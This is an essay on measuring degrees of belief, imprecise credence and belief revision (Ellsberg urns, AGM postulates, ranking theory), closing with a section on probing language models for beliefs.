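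We can't tell from Nora's first three answers whether her underlying credences are coherent. We can calculate *d* from the 10-point excess and then use the formula to get coherent credences of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20, but almost any three answers with a modest excess would fit some coherent credences equally well. We could test this with her answers about the train. If *d* is the same for every question, her answers for "rain, train late" and "dry, train late" should also add up to 10 points more than her answer for "train late".

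The second group of Dublin students gave enough answers for such a test. The average excess was always positive, but it ranged from 11 to more than 40 points across pairs and combinations, with standard errors of only about 3.5 points. Slightly higher error rates for combinations can't explain such a wide range. The error rate may vary between events, but a model with a separate rate for every event could fit almost any answers, including those of someone with incoherent credences.

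## Can imprecise belief be measured?

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler both assume that Nora has a single exact credence, even though her answers vary. That may be reasonable for a train she has taken for ten years. But when she has hardly any evidence, she may have no exact credence, and a model that assigns her one would misdescribe her even if she answered without error.

### Ellsberg's urns

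In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. Many people would rather draw from the urn with known contents, both when the prize is for drawing a red ball and when it is for drawing a black one. Ellsberg tried such choices on fellow theorists and reported that several of them, apparently including Savage, broke Savage's axioms.

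No exact credences explain both choices if people simply want the best chance of the prize. Someone who prefers the known urn for red must have a credence below 0.5 in drawing red from the other urn. Since she also prefers the known urn for black, her credence in drawing black from the other urn must be below 0.5 too, but the two credences should add up to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who want to keep exact credences reply that a credence of 0.5 based on ample evidence is more stable, because a few draws would hardly change it. This is true, but both credences are still 0.5 when people bet, so the difference in stability doesn't explain why they prefer one urn.

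Imprecise credence offers an explanation. Suppose a person's credence in drawing red from the unknown urn ranges from 0 to 1. A widely used rule, α-maxmin, values a bet at α times the lowest probability of winning plus (1 − α) times the highest. If α is 0.6, a bet on either colour is as good to her as a 40% chance of the prize, so she prefers the known urn both times. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026) point out in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* that the same rule can make people prefer unknown chances. If the urns held ten colours instead of two, a bet on one colour from the unknown urn would still be worth a 40% chance, but the known urn would offer only 10%.

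*Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* found that people's choices showed both a dislike of unknown chances and a tendency to treat all likelihoods as closer to fifty-fifty, which makes unlikely events more attractive to bet on. People with more of the second tendency were less likely to own shares or a private business.

### What a range might mean

Suppose Nora is on holiday in a city whose trains she has never used. We ask how likely the next train is to be late, and she says "between 40% and 70%". She might mean any of these things:

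- Her confidence has no exact value. Every number from 0.4 to 0.7 fits her opinion equally well, and more thought without more evidence would not narrow it down.
- She has an exact credence of 0.55 but can't tell what it is, much as she might know that a room is warm without knowing its temperature.
- She knows that her credence is about 0.55 and gives a range to save effort or to avoid sounding too exact.
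- She is thinking about bets. She would pay no more than 40p for a ticket worth £1 if the train is late, and would not sell one for less than 70p, because she dislikes gambling on unknown chances.

Nora could also be unsure about a fact outside her own mind. If she thinks it equally likely that 40% or 70% of the city's trains run late, her credence that the next one will be late is exactly 0.55. Probabilities assigned to other probabilities, like hers for the two rates, are called second-order. They give each possibility a weight, whereas a plain set of probability functions has no weights. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (Hibshman and Weninger, 2021) combines the two ideas by adding further layers of confidence to such a set.

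### Asking for ranges

*Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) reports an attempt to separate rounding from imprecision in the Health and Retirement Study. In 2016, interviewers asked people never diagnosed with dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it. They then asked whether the answer was exact or rounded. People who said they had rounded answered again without rounding, and could give a range.

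Of the 1,255 people in the analysis, 35% said their first number was exact, 14% replaced a rounded number with another single number, and 47% gave a range or, in a few cases, were too unsure to give one. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. People who first said 50% gave ranges about as often as the whole sample did, so an answer of 50% was not a special sign of ignorance in this sample.

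Among the 442 people who gave a number and then a range, the number fell outside the range 31% of the time, and in about half of these cases it was more than ten points outside. The ranges were therefore not always just less precise versions of the first answers. Of the 78 people who gave a range first and then had to choose a number, 91% chose one inside the range. Giustinelli and colleagues treat the later answer as the true belief and the first as a hasty approximation. But the follow-up question may also have led people to change their minds.

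The wording may also have affected how wide the ranges were. Interviewers gave "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent" as examples, which are 10 or 20 points wide. More than 60% of the ranges people gave were also 10 or 20 points wide.

There is better evidence that the ranges reflect a lack of information. When interviewers asked people about their chance of entering a nursing home, 46% of answers were imprecise. The share fell to 27% when people had to suppose that they would not develop dementia, and to 25% when they had to suppose that they would. A general habit of rounding would not explain the drop. Some people may have learned that calling an answer exact spared them another question, which could also have lowered the share. But the share was about the same for dementia and for nursing homes before the suppositions were added.

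### Betting on one's own probability

Researchers can ask people to bet on how accurate their probability is, instead of asking for a range. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, showed 118 students a grid of 100 black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds, long enough to count them. A computer then picked a square at random. Students stated the probability that it was white, and could win $3 if they were within three percentage points of the correct figure. They then chose between keeping this bet and taking a known chance of winning $3. If a student switched to the known chance once it passed 70%, the researchers took her to be 70% confident in her stated probability.

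Students were more confident after a long look. They then saw the result of a test of the chosen square's colour, which was correct 60% or 80% of the time, and stated a new probability. In theory, their confidence in the first probability should not affect the second. Suppose a student thinks it equally likely that 30 or 70 of the squares are white, and a test that is right 80% of the time indicates white. If there are 30, the new probability that the chosen square is white is 0.24/0.38, or 63%. If there are 70, it is 0.56/0.62, or 90%. The test result also makes 70 more likely than before, so the two possibilities now have weights of 0.38 and 0.62. The weighted average is 80%, the same as for a student who counted exactly 50 white squares.

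The students changed their probabilities too little, by an average of 8 points after a short look and 12 after a long one. The confidence they reported did not by itself predict how much they changed their probabilities, but it did when Chan and colleagues used the length of the look to isolate changes in confidence. In that analysis, each extra point of confidence reduced the change by 0.175 points relative to the correct change.

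This assumes that a longer look affected updating only by raising confidence. It may have had other effects, since an exact count is easier to remember and rely on. Every student also did the short looks first, so practice or boredom could have contributed. The measure of confidence also assumes that students neither like nor dislike unknown chances. A student who disliked them would switch to the known chance early and appear less confident than she was. Finally, the measure needs a correct probability for comparison, which was available for the grid but is not for Nora's holiday train.

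### Separating belief from attitude

Attitudes to unknown chances also distort matching probabilities, the known chances that people find as good as a bet on an event. Abdellaoui and colleagues give the example of a bag of yellow and green chips. A person's matching probability is 0.66 for yellow and 0.26 for green, which add up to only 0.92. On the α-maxmin rule, her credence in yellow could range from 0.5 to 0.9 with α at 0.6, or from 0.65 to 0.75 with α at 0.9. She might even have an exact credence of 0.7 in yellow, with each matching probability 0.04 below her credence because the chances are unknown. The two matching probabilities are not enough to determine the two ends of her credence range and her attitude to unknown chances.

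Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, get further with three events, exactly one of which must happen. They used movements in the Amsterdam stock index, and asked for matching probabilities for each event and each pair. Here are invented answers from one person:

| Event | Credence | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by more than 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
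| Changes by 0.2% or less | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Rises by more than 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Falls by more than 0.2%, or changes by less | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Falls or rises by more than 0.2% | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Changes by 0.2% or less, or rises by more | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If the person's credences are coherent, they average 1/3 for single events and 2/3 for pairs, whatever their individual values. We can therefore measure her attitudes without knowing her credences, by seeing how far her matching probabilities depart from those averages. Her matching probabilities average 0.333 for single events and 0.567 for pairs.

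The two averages should add up to 1, and the shortfall of 0.10 measures her aversion to unknown chances. They should also differ by 1/3, but they differ by only 0.233. Multiplying this second shortfall, 0.1, by 3 gives 0.30, which measures her insensitivity to likelihood. This insensitivity index is 0 for someone who distinguishes single events from pairs as sharply as they should, and 1 for someone who treats them alike. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to other groups of events whose unknown credences cancel out.

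If matching probabilities lie on a straight line when plotted against credences, we can also recover the credences. The slope of the line is 1 minus the insensitivity, which is 0.7 here. Its height at a credence of zero is half the difference between insensitivity and aversion, which is 0.1. A matching probability of 0.45 therefore means a credence of (0.45 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.5. The six answers also let us partly test whether the line is straight, because if it is, the matching probabilities for each event and its opposite should add up to the same total. Here the total is 0.90 for all three pairs.

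In the experiment, 99 students in Rotterdam gave usable answers. Some of them had only 25 seconds for each question in the first part. Time pressure raised average insensitivity from about 0.15 to 0.34 but had no detectable effect on aversion, which was close to zero throughout. We should expect this result if insensitivity depends on how well people think through the likelihoods and aversion is a matter of taste.

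### Matching a range to an urn

To measure the range itself, Abdellaoui and colleagues compare bets on events with bets on an urn whose contents are only partly known. Suppose a person's credence that the next chip will be yellow rather than green ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. If an urn of 100 red and blue balls has at least 50 red and at least 10 blue, the probability of red also lies between 0.5 and 0.9. She should find a bet on yellow as good as a bet on red, and a bet on green as good as a bet on blue. Her attitude to ambiguity affects both bets in each pair equally, so it does not change whether they match. Under the α-maxmin rule, no other urn makes both pairs match unless α is exactly one half.

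The researchers find this urn through a series of choices because, according to a 2012 proof they cite, no continuous, strictly proper scoring rule exists for such ranges. In their main experiment, 101 students in Paris each considered six bags of green and yellow chips, and learned the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws from each bag. They gave their ranges for three of the bags through choices, with €20 at stake, and stated them directly for the other three. The table gives the median widths of the ranges in percentage points.

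| Earlier draws | Half green: choices | Half green: stated | Quarter green: choices | Quarter green: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| 20 | 48 | 50 | 33 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 27 |

The ranges inferred from people's choices narrowed sharply as evidence accumulated, which strongly supports that method. When half the draws were green, the stated ranges did not narrow at all. Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated ranges are a fair guide to group averages, except when people have plenty of information. They are a poorer guide to individuals, since the correlation between people's average range widths under the two methods was only 0.23.

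The method assumes that people feel the same about the unknown balls as about the event. Nora might prefer to bet on trains, which she knows something about, even if the two ranges were equal. The method also assumes that people don't replace the urn's range with an exact credence. Someone who treated each unknown ball as equally likely to be red or blue would judge the urn only by the middle of its range. If her credence in yellow were exactly 0.7, she would find an urn with 70 red and 30 blue balls just as good as one with 50 red, 10 blue and 40 unknown. Her choices between the event and the urns could then suggest a range even though her credence was exact.

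### What choices leave open

A sceptic can argue that choices alone will never show whether a belief is imprecise. We explained the six answers of the person who bet on the stock index with exact credences and a tendency to underreact to likelihood. We could instead assume that her credence for every event is a range 30 points wide, such as 0.35 to 0.65 for a fall, and set α at two thirds. Her matching probability for a fall would be ⅔ × 0.35 + ⅓ × 0.65, which is again 0.45, and her other five answers would also stay the same. Baillon and colleagues acknowledge that their index can be read either as insensitivity or as the amount of ambiguity a person perceives.

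This resembles Zynda's objection that different credences can fit the same preferences if we change the rule for valuing gambles. Elliott replied by keeping the rule of expected value fixed. That is harder here, because Ellsberg's choices are a reason to doubt that rule. More data can still rule out particular models. In a further experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues, business students bet on exam marks, and some events produced wider ranges than others, contrary to the model that gives every event the same width.

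Existing data do even less to distinguish sets of probabilities from Dempster-Shafer functions, named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. These functions measure how strongly a person's evidence supports each proposition, and allow some of the evidence to support neither the proposition nor its negation. Suppose 0.4 of Nora's evidence supports a late train, 0.3 supports a punctual one, and 0.3 is neutral. Her degree of belief in a late train is 0.4, and its plausibility, which adds the neutral evidence, is 0.7. These two numbers form the same range, 0.4 to 0.7, that she gave us on holiday.

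Every Dempster-Shafer function matches a set of probability functions, but not every set matches a Dempster-Shafer function. Suppose Nora's credence is exactly 0.80 in rain and 0.65 in a late train, and she has no idea how the two are related. In the set of probability functions that fit her beliefs, the lowest probability is 0.45 for both happening and 0.80 for at least one, which add up to 1.25. In a Dempster-Shafer function, the degrees of belief in "both" and "at least one" must add up to at least as much as those in rain and a late train, which here is 1.45. So no Dempster-Shafer function matches her set.

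A researcher could therefore look for this pattern by asking people for the lower ends of four ranges. In the dementia study, participants gave one range per event, which a Dempster-Shafer function can always match. In the exam experiment, they gave ranges for nested events, such as a mark of at most 10 or at most 12. A Dempster-Shafer function can match any such ranges if both ends rise as the events get larger.

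Second-order probabilities are no easier to identify. Someone who thinks Ellsberg's unknown urn is equally likely to be all red or all black has an exact credence of 0.5 in red, yet she may avoid that urn because she dislikes being unsure of the chance. In principle, the way she updates could distinguish her from someone with an unweighted set. In the example with 30 or 70 white squares, an unweighted set would give a range of 63% to 90% after the test, whereas second-order probabilities would give 80%. But Chan and colleagues asked only for single numbers. If they had asked for ranges, a student with second-order probabilities might also have answered "63 to 90", meaning the figures she thought possible.

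We might do better by letting people decline to choose. *Subjective multi-prior probability* (Alon and Lehrer, 2012) states conditions under which incomplete comparisons of likelihood match a set of probabilities. One event then counts as at least as likely as another only if every member of the set agrees. Suppose Nora has no preference between £10 if the holiday train is late and a 55% chance of £10. If her credence that the train will be late is exactly 0.55, and she has no other stake in it or dislike of unknown chances, she should prefer the second option once we raise its chance to 56%. If her credence ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, she may still have no preference at 60%. A forced choice would hide this. But if we let her say that she can't decide, we are relying on her own report again, and she might say the same if she had an exact credence but didn't know what it was.

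## Can outright belief and its revision be measured?

According to the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, outright belief is just high credence. If this is true, researchers can find out what someone believes by asking for their credences and applying a cut-off. Otherwise, researchers need a separate way to measure outright belief.

### Does one threshold fit?

Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and Nora believes whatever she gives a credence of at least 0.95. As with the 500 trains, her beliefs are inconsistent, because she believes of each ticket that it will lose (0.99) but is certain that one will win. She also doesn't believe everything that follows from her beliefs. She believes that the first five tickets will all lose (0.95) and that the sixth will lose (0.99), but not that all six will lose (0.94). A threshold of 0.995 would solve both problems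 for this lottery, but they would return in a lottery with 1,000 tickets. Only a threshold of 1 avoids them in every such lottery, and then Nora, whose credence in rain is 0.80, would not believe that it will rain.

According to Jackson, philosophers have defended a threshold of 1, a fixed threshold below 1, a vague one, and one that changes with the context or the stakes. We could test a fixed threshold on one person by asking separately for her credences and her beliefs. If Nora has a credence of 0.80 that it will rain and says she believes it, but has a credence of 0.99 that ticket 1 will lose and says she doesn't believe it, no fixed threshold fits her. A threshold that changes with the stakes is harder to refute, because we would also have to know what she thought was at stake each time.

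Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, studied how people interpret others' high credences. In part of a 723-person study, two characters answered a survey. Alex said, for example, that there is alien life on Earth, and Blaine said that there is a 98% chance of it. A credence of 0.98 would pass most thresholds for belief below 1, but participants judged Alex to be more certain. They also thought Blaine was more likely to change their mind if shown contrary evidence, and more interested in having accurate beliefs. These two differences remained after the researchers controlled for judged certainty.

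The questions may have exaggerated the contrast. Participants read that one character would change their mind and the other would resist, and had to say which was which, so even a weak association could have determined their answers. The study also didn't compare high credences with lower ones, so it can't show at what credence, if any, people start to say that someone believes a claim.

### Are belief and credence separate states?

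Dualists think that people have both beliefs and credences, and that neither consists in the other. Weisberg defends this view on psychological grounds in *Belief In Psyontology* (2020). As Jackson summarises the argument, people sometimes treat a proposition as simply true and at other times as uncertain. She also cites Johnson and others (2020), who argue that people tend to ignore small probabilities when they base a prediction on an uncertain judgement.

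We could test Nora for this habit by asking how likely the train is to be late. She should say 65% if she allows for the 20% chance of a dry day, but 75% if she treats the rain as settled. We could tell which she was doing if we also asked how likely rain is and how likely a delay is in each kind of weather, as long as she answered precisely. Someone who rounds to the nearest 25% would say 75% either way.

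Those who think belief is just high credence can reply that Nora takes a shortcut when she ignores the chance of a dry day, like someone who leaves out the pence when adding up a bill, and that this doesn't require a belief separate from her credence. She might take the shortcut when choosing her shoes but not when deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors, as we would expect if the threshold for belief changes with the stakes. Some dualists answer that belief rules out small possibilities of error, which high credence can't do. To decide between these accounts, we would need to know whether Nora keeps a settled opinion from one task to the next or simplifies afresh each time.

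Other evidence comes from how people describe beliefs. *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief* contrasts "bribery is immoral", which is natural to state in yes-or-no terms, with a claim about who will win an election, which is more natural as a probability. Because the subject matter makes such a difference, Vesga and colleagues kept it fixed. In their first study, 383 American adults each read one of several stories. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole from a charity. In one version, Adam rejects the rumour because it doesn't fit what he knows about John, but he would accept strong evidence of guilt. In the other, he rejects it out of loyalty and would have trouble accepting even strong evidence.

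Participants' judgments of how certain the character was did not differ detectably between the two versions. But when the character had a motive such as loyalty, the odds that participants preferred a yes-or-no description of the belief to a probabilistic one were about 1.7 times as high, and the odds that they completed the story with "believes" rather than "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high. Earlier research found a similar difference between religious and everyday claims. English speakers are more likely to say that someone "believes" that Jesus turned water into wine but "thinks" that a wine is a merlot. *To Believe Is Not to Think* (Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann, 2021) reports a comparable distinction among speakers of Mandarin and of Fante, a language of Ghana.

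Jackson counts a preliminary version of this research as tentative support for dualism, but the support is weak. Dualists hold that one person can have both a belief and a credence about the same thing, whereas these participants were distinguishing a person who follows the evidence from one who is loyal. We can describe that difference with credences alone. Both Adams might start with a credence of 0.9 that John is innocent, but a signed confession would lower the evidence-following Adam's credence to 0.1 and the loyal Adam's only to 0.8. According to *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, some philosophers would deny that an attitude like the loyal Adam's is a belief, and would compare it to make-believe that expresses who he is.

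The studies also measure what people attribute to others, which may not match people's actual mental states. Vesga and colleagues accept this and claim only indirect support for the idea that people really have several kinds of belief. They reason that we would be unlikely to distinguish kinds of belief when predicting behaviour unless the distinction were real. *I hear you feel confident* argues similarly for dualism, on the grounds that we seem to track other people's credences as we track their emotions, but their beliefs as bare representations of the world. Yet we could benefit from tracking confidence and opinion separately even if both came from one underlying state, just as a driver benefits from separate readings of speed and distance.

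A different reductive view treats belief as the basic state, so Nora's credence of 0.80 in rain is her belief that rain is 80% likely. Holton supports this view with the breast cancer problem, which people solve more easily when it is stated in counts than in percentages. He argues that if people's attitudes came in degrees, the percentages should have supplied exactly what the calculation needs. Jackson replies that every side accepts that people have some beliefs about probabilities, so their usefulness in reasoning doesn't show that all credences consist of such beliefs.

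Animals are a harder case for this view. The rats that waited longer for water when they were more likely to be right seem to have degrees of confidence, but they may have no concept of probability. Defenders reply that a creature must either have a simple concept like "probably" or lack credences, in which case some process below the level of belief explains its behaviour. If the rats lack credences, their waiting times don't measure credence.

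### The black swan

We also need to know how people revise their beliefs. The AGM model sets out how a rational person would. *Non-Classical Reasoning* (Denny, 2019) retells an example from Gärdenfors. Suppose a warden believes that all European swans are white, that the bird in her trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is in Europe. Her beliefs imply that the bird is white, but when she opens the trap, she sees that it is black.

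In the model, she revises her beliefs in two steps. In the first, called contraction, she stops believing that the bird is white, so she must give up at least one of the four beliefs that together imply it. In the second, called expansion, she adds the belief that the bird is black and draws the consequences. If she gives up the generalisation about swans, she also has to decide how much of it to keep. She could still believe that all European swans except this one are white, or only that all European swans outside Sweden are white.

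Eight postulates state what a rational revision must be like:

| Postulate | What it requires of the warden |
|---|---|
| Closure | Her new beliefs include all their logical consequences. |
| Success | She believes what she has just learned. |
| Inclusion | She believes nothing beyond what follows from her old beliefs and the new information together. |
| Vacuity | If the new information is compatible with her old beliefs, she gives up none of them. |
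| Consistency | Her new beliefs are consistent, unless the new information contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | Two logically equivalent pieces of information change her beliefs in the same way. |
| Superexpansion and subexpansion | If learning A leaves her with beliefs compatible with B, then learning "A and B" has the same result as learning A and then adding B. |

The postulates do not determine which belief the warden should give up. She can conclude that the bird isn't a swan, or that it isn't from Sweden. She would even satisfy all eight if she responded to every contradiction by giving up every belief except the new information and its consequences. But when the new information is consistent with what she already believes, she must keep all her beliefs.

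Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, treats real-life counterexamples to the postulates as irrational revisions, so no experiment could refute the postulates. We can still ask how often people conform to them.

### Testing the postulates on people

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, gave people short sets of statements followed by a contradiction. In one problem, participants read the rule that people find it hard to concentrate if they are worried, the fact that a certain person was worried, and then that this person could concentrate. In the first experiment, 62 people explained such contradictions, and 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify changed or rejected a rule rather than a fact. For example, a participant might suggest that worried people with good ways of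 coping can still concentrate. In the second experiment, 60 people received explanations of this kind from a source described as trustworthy and then revised the statements. The corresponding figure for their revisions was 86%.

Vasileiou and colleagues call giving up a rule "non-minimal" because a rule carries more information than a single fact. But they note that classical theories allow giving up either, so these results show a preference among permitted revisions. The third experiment, with another 60 people, replaced each rule with four statements about particular cases. In 67% of the classified answers, people changed more statements than they had to. On average, they changed 2.1 and 2.9 statements in the two kinds of problem where one change was enough, and 3.8 where at most two were necessary.

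Even these larger changes are compatible with the AGM postulates, which allow people to give up as much as they like when new information contradicts their beliefs. The changes may not even conflict with the idea that helped to motivate the postulates, that people should give up as little as possible, because participants had learned the explanation as well as the contradiction. If one worried person can concentrate because they have good ways of coping, that is a reason to doubt that the next worried person will have trouble concentrating. The experiments also can't test the success postulate, because the researchers intended people to accept the contradicting statement and, in the first experiment, set aside explanations that denied it.

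In *An Empirical Investigation for Patterns of Belief Change in Human Reasoning*, Baker (2022) tested the postulates more directly. Baker split each postulate into a premise and a conclusion, and translated both into English using statements about people in various jobs. Thirty-five people rated the plausibility of each part from 1 to 10, and Baker counted a rating above 5 as acceptance. People accepted both the premise and the conclusion in 78% of cases, and the premise alone in only 9%. Among the participants, 46% never accepted a premise alone, and another 37% did so once. Baker concludes that people tend to reason in line with the postulates.

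These figures are less impressive than they look, because people accepted most statements of either kind. Across all the postulates, they accepted 87% of premises and 84% of conclusions. (Some premises were logical truths, which Baker left out of the survey and counted as accepted.) Even if accepting a premise had nothing to do with accepting its conclusion, we would expect people to accept the premise but reject the conclusion only about 14% of the time. Baker tested each postulate separately, and only consistency showed a clear link between premise and conclusion. For closure, success and superexpansion, the test was impossible because nobody had rejected the premise. Extensionality did worst, with nine of the 13 people who accepted its premise rejecting its conclusion. Denny's earlier survey had suggested that people use success, closure and vacuity, but none of these had a statistically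 significant result in Baker's survey.

Even perfect agreement would not show that people's beliefs follow the postulates. People can find a rule plausible and still break it, as many do when they contradict themselves despite knowing they shouldn't. They can also follow a rule that looks baffling when written out, much as children follow rules of grammar they could not state. To find out how people revise their beliefs, we have to record what they believe before and after we give them new information.

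Vacuity would be a good postulate to test like this, because it conflicts with the Lockean thesis. Suppose Nora believes that it will rain tomorrow and has no belief about the train. She then learns that the train will be on time. This is compatible with what she believes, so vacuity requires her to keep believing that it will rain. But her credence in rain should fall from 0.80 to 0.20/0.35, or 0.57, so under the Lockean thesis with a threshold of 0.7, she would stop believing it. Researchers could ask many people in Nora's position whether they still think it will rain, since any one person might change their mind for some other reason.

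### Measuring ranks

Ranking theory agrees with AGM here. Nora's ranks for "rain, train on time" and "dry, train on time" are 0 and 1, so she keeps her belief in rain when she learns that the train will be on time. The theory also gives a different answer about the lottery. The rank of "some ticket will win" equals the lowest rank given to any individual ticket's winning, and it is 0 because Nora doesn't disbelieve that some ticket will win. If she treats all the tickets alike, each ticket's winning has rank 0, and she has no belief about whether any particular ticket will lose. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, add that the threshold for belief could be set higher than 0 and her beliefs would still be consistent and closed under logic.

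Ranks are useful for measurement only if the numbers represent more than an order. Matthias Hild and Wolfgang Spohn proved in 2008 that they can. Their method uses repeated contractions, in which a person withdraws one belief and then another without replacing them. If she does this as ranking theory prescribes, her pattern of withdrawals in sequences of two is enough to determine all her ranks except for the choice of unit.

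Suppose Nora believes that the café is open, that her umbrella is at the office and that her friend Tom lives in Leeds, and she sees no connection between these beliefs. We ask her to stop believing that two of them are both true, and see which she gives up.

| Step | She stops believing that both are true | What she gives up | What we learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Café and umbrella | Both beliefs | She holds them equally firmly. |
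| 2, from her original beliefs | Café and Tom | The café only | She holds the belief about Tom more firmly. |
| 3, straight after step 2 | Tom and umbrella | Both beliefs | She now holds these two equally firmly. |

Let *a* be how firmly she believes that the café is open, which is the rank of its being closed, and let *b* be how firmly she believes that Tom has not moved, which is the rank of his having moved. By step 1, her belief about the umbrella also has firmness *a*. In step 2, she concedes that the café may be closed or Tom may have moved. In the theory, this lowers the rank of every possibility in which at least one of these is true by the same amount, just enough to bring the likeliest to 0. That amount is *a*, so her belief about Tom now has firmness *b* − *a*. Her belief about the umbrella is unconnected with the other two, so it still has firmness *a*. In step 3, she gives up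 her beliefs about both Tom and the umbrella, so they must be equally firm. Therefore *b* − *a* = *a*, and *b* is twice *a*.

The ranks could be 1 and 2, or 10 and 20, but not 1 and 3. With 1 and 3, Nora would have kept her belief about Tom in step 3. On Huber's interpretation, she would need twice as many independent informants to stop disbelieving that Tom has moved as to stop disbelieving that the café is closed. The ratio doesn't show how she compares with other people, however. If Nora and Tom each have a belief with rank 2, we can't conclude that they hold those beliefs equally firmly, because each person's ranks have a separate unit. Economists have the same difficulty when they compare how much two people want something.

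The method assumes that Nora follows the theory, but we can check this by measuring the same ratio with other beliefs. Suppose she also believes that her library book is due on Friday, just as firmly as she holds the belief about the café. If we repeat steps 2 and 3 with the book in place of the umbrella, she should again give up both beliefs at the end. If she keeps the belief about Tom, no set of ranks describes her, unless she made a mistake or connects the book with one of the other beliefs.

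### What experiments have tested

When Kern-Isberner and colleagues reviewed the research, nobody had directly tested ranking theory by asking people how strongly they disbelieved things, and Hild and Spohn's procedure had not been used in experiments the way betting has been used to measure credences. In the closest study, from 2002, Rui Da Silva Neves and others asked people to judge how possible things were and checked their answers against rules for drawing conclusions that have exceptions. Possibility theory has the same mathematical structure as ranking theory, but its developers deliberately left open what its numbers mean.

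Other researchers have used ranks to model existing psychological results. People take longer over a task when it involves processing an implausible sentence, and a 2017 model reproduces the delay by assuming that readers revise ranks as they go. Marco Ragni and others tried to use ranks to explain why people abandon valid inferences. When people are told that Lisa has an essay to write, and that she will study late in the library if she has one, most conclude that she will study late. They become much more reluctant when they are also told that she will study there if the library is open. Ranks did not reproduce this reluctance without further assumptions about what people already knew, such as that libraries close. Because the model needs these assumptions, its fit to the data gives it only limited support.

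A third group of experiments tested what ranking theory implies about the word "if". Spohn suggests that "if A, B" often expresses that A is a reason for B. In ranking theory, A is a reason for B if a person would believe B more firmly given A than given its negation. This would explain why "if the café is open, Tom lives in Leeds" sounds wrong. On another view, Nora should accept that sentence, because she would believe that Tom lives in Leeds on the supposition that the café is open. Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and others found support for Spohn's suggestion in people's ratings of "if" sentences, though individuals varied. But probability theory defines a reason in nearly the same way, so the ratings are little help in deciding whether people have ranks or credences.

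Peter Juslin and others found in 2011 that people neglect base rates less when they receive the numbers as logarithms, which they can add instead of multiplying. Ranks also combine by addition, so they may suit how people naturally combine evidence.

Kern-Isberner and colleagues suggest why direct tests are missing. Expressing a belief as disbelief in its negation is awkward. A scale with belief on one side of zero and disbelief on the other is more natural, but its two halves obey different rules. Since ranks have no upper limit, people also have no reference point like the middle of the probability scale to help them choose a number.

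The withdrawal procedure avoids asking for numbers, but it has practical problems. People seldom give up a belief for no reason. If we tell Nora that the website with the café's opening hours is out of date, she may also doubt other things she read there, and step 2 will no longer measure what we wanted. If we ask her just to imagine giving the belief up, we learn only what she thinks she would do. We would also have to restore her original beliefs between steps 1 and 2, and she may not be as sure about the café as she was before.

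## Can the beliefs of language models be measured?

We would have to restore Nora's original beliefs after each question to measure her ranks. We can't do this with a person, but we can with a language model. A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and is then trained further to answer users. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so every new conversation starts from the same state. Researchers can ask one model hundreds of thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, without earlier answers affecting later ones. If the weights are public, researchers can also record and alter the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token.

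Methods that rely on payment don't carry over to language models. We can promise a model £10 if it rains, but we can't pay it, and it may not care about money. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, and recommended looking for them in the models' activations.

### Four conditions for a belief

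Suppose some pattern of activations differs between true and false statements. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating it as a belief, each of which a pattern can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the pattern marks statements correctly on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the marks fit together logically or probabilistically, and don't change when we rephrase a statement.
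- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the pattern works for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on the pattern, as it would on a belief, when it produces its output.

Although beliefs can be false, requiring accuracy is similar to what we do when we interpret a speaker of an unknown language. We start by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can attribute mistakes to her once we understand her words.

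Accuracy is not enough to show that a pattern in a model's activations represents truth. The pattern might instead mark statements that most Westerners believe, or that are easy to verify online, since these properties coincide with truth on settled questions. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe, a small separate program that uses a model's activations to classify statements as true or false. It did well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

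Coherence isn't enough either, because the statements that are true in a fictional world can be consistent with one another, and a probe that picked them out would pass a test of coherence. Requiring uniformity would help to rule out such probes, but Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that truth can correspond to different directions in the activations for positive and negative statements, even when both are about cities.

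### Betting against a model

Researchers can test the coherence of a model's stated probabilities without looking inside the model. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat those probabilities as betting odds. They calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by dividing a total stake of £1 among bets for or against any of the events the model gave probabilities for. This profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

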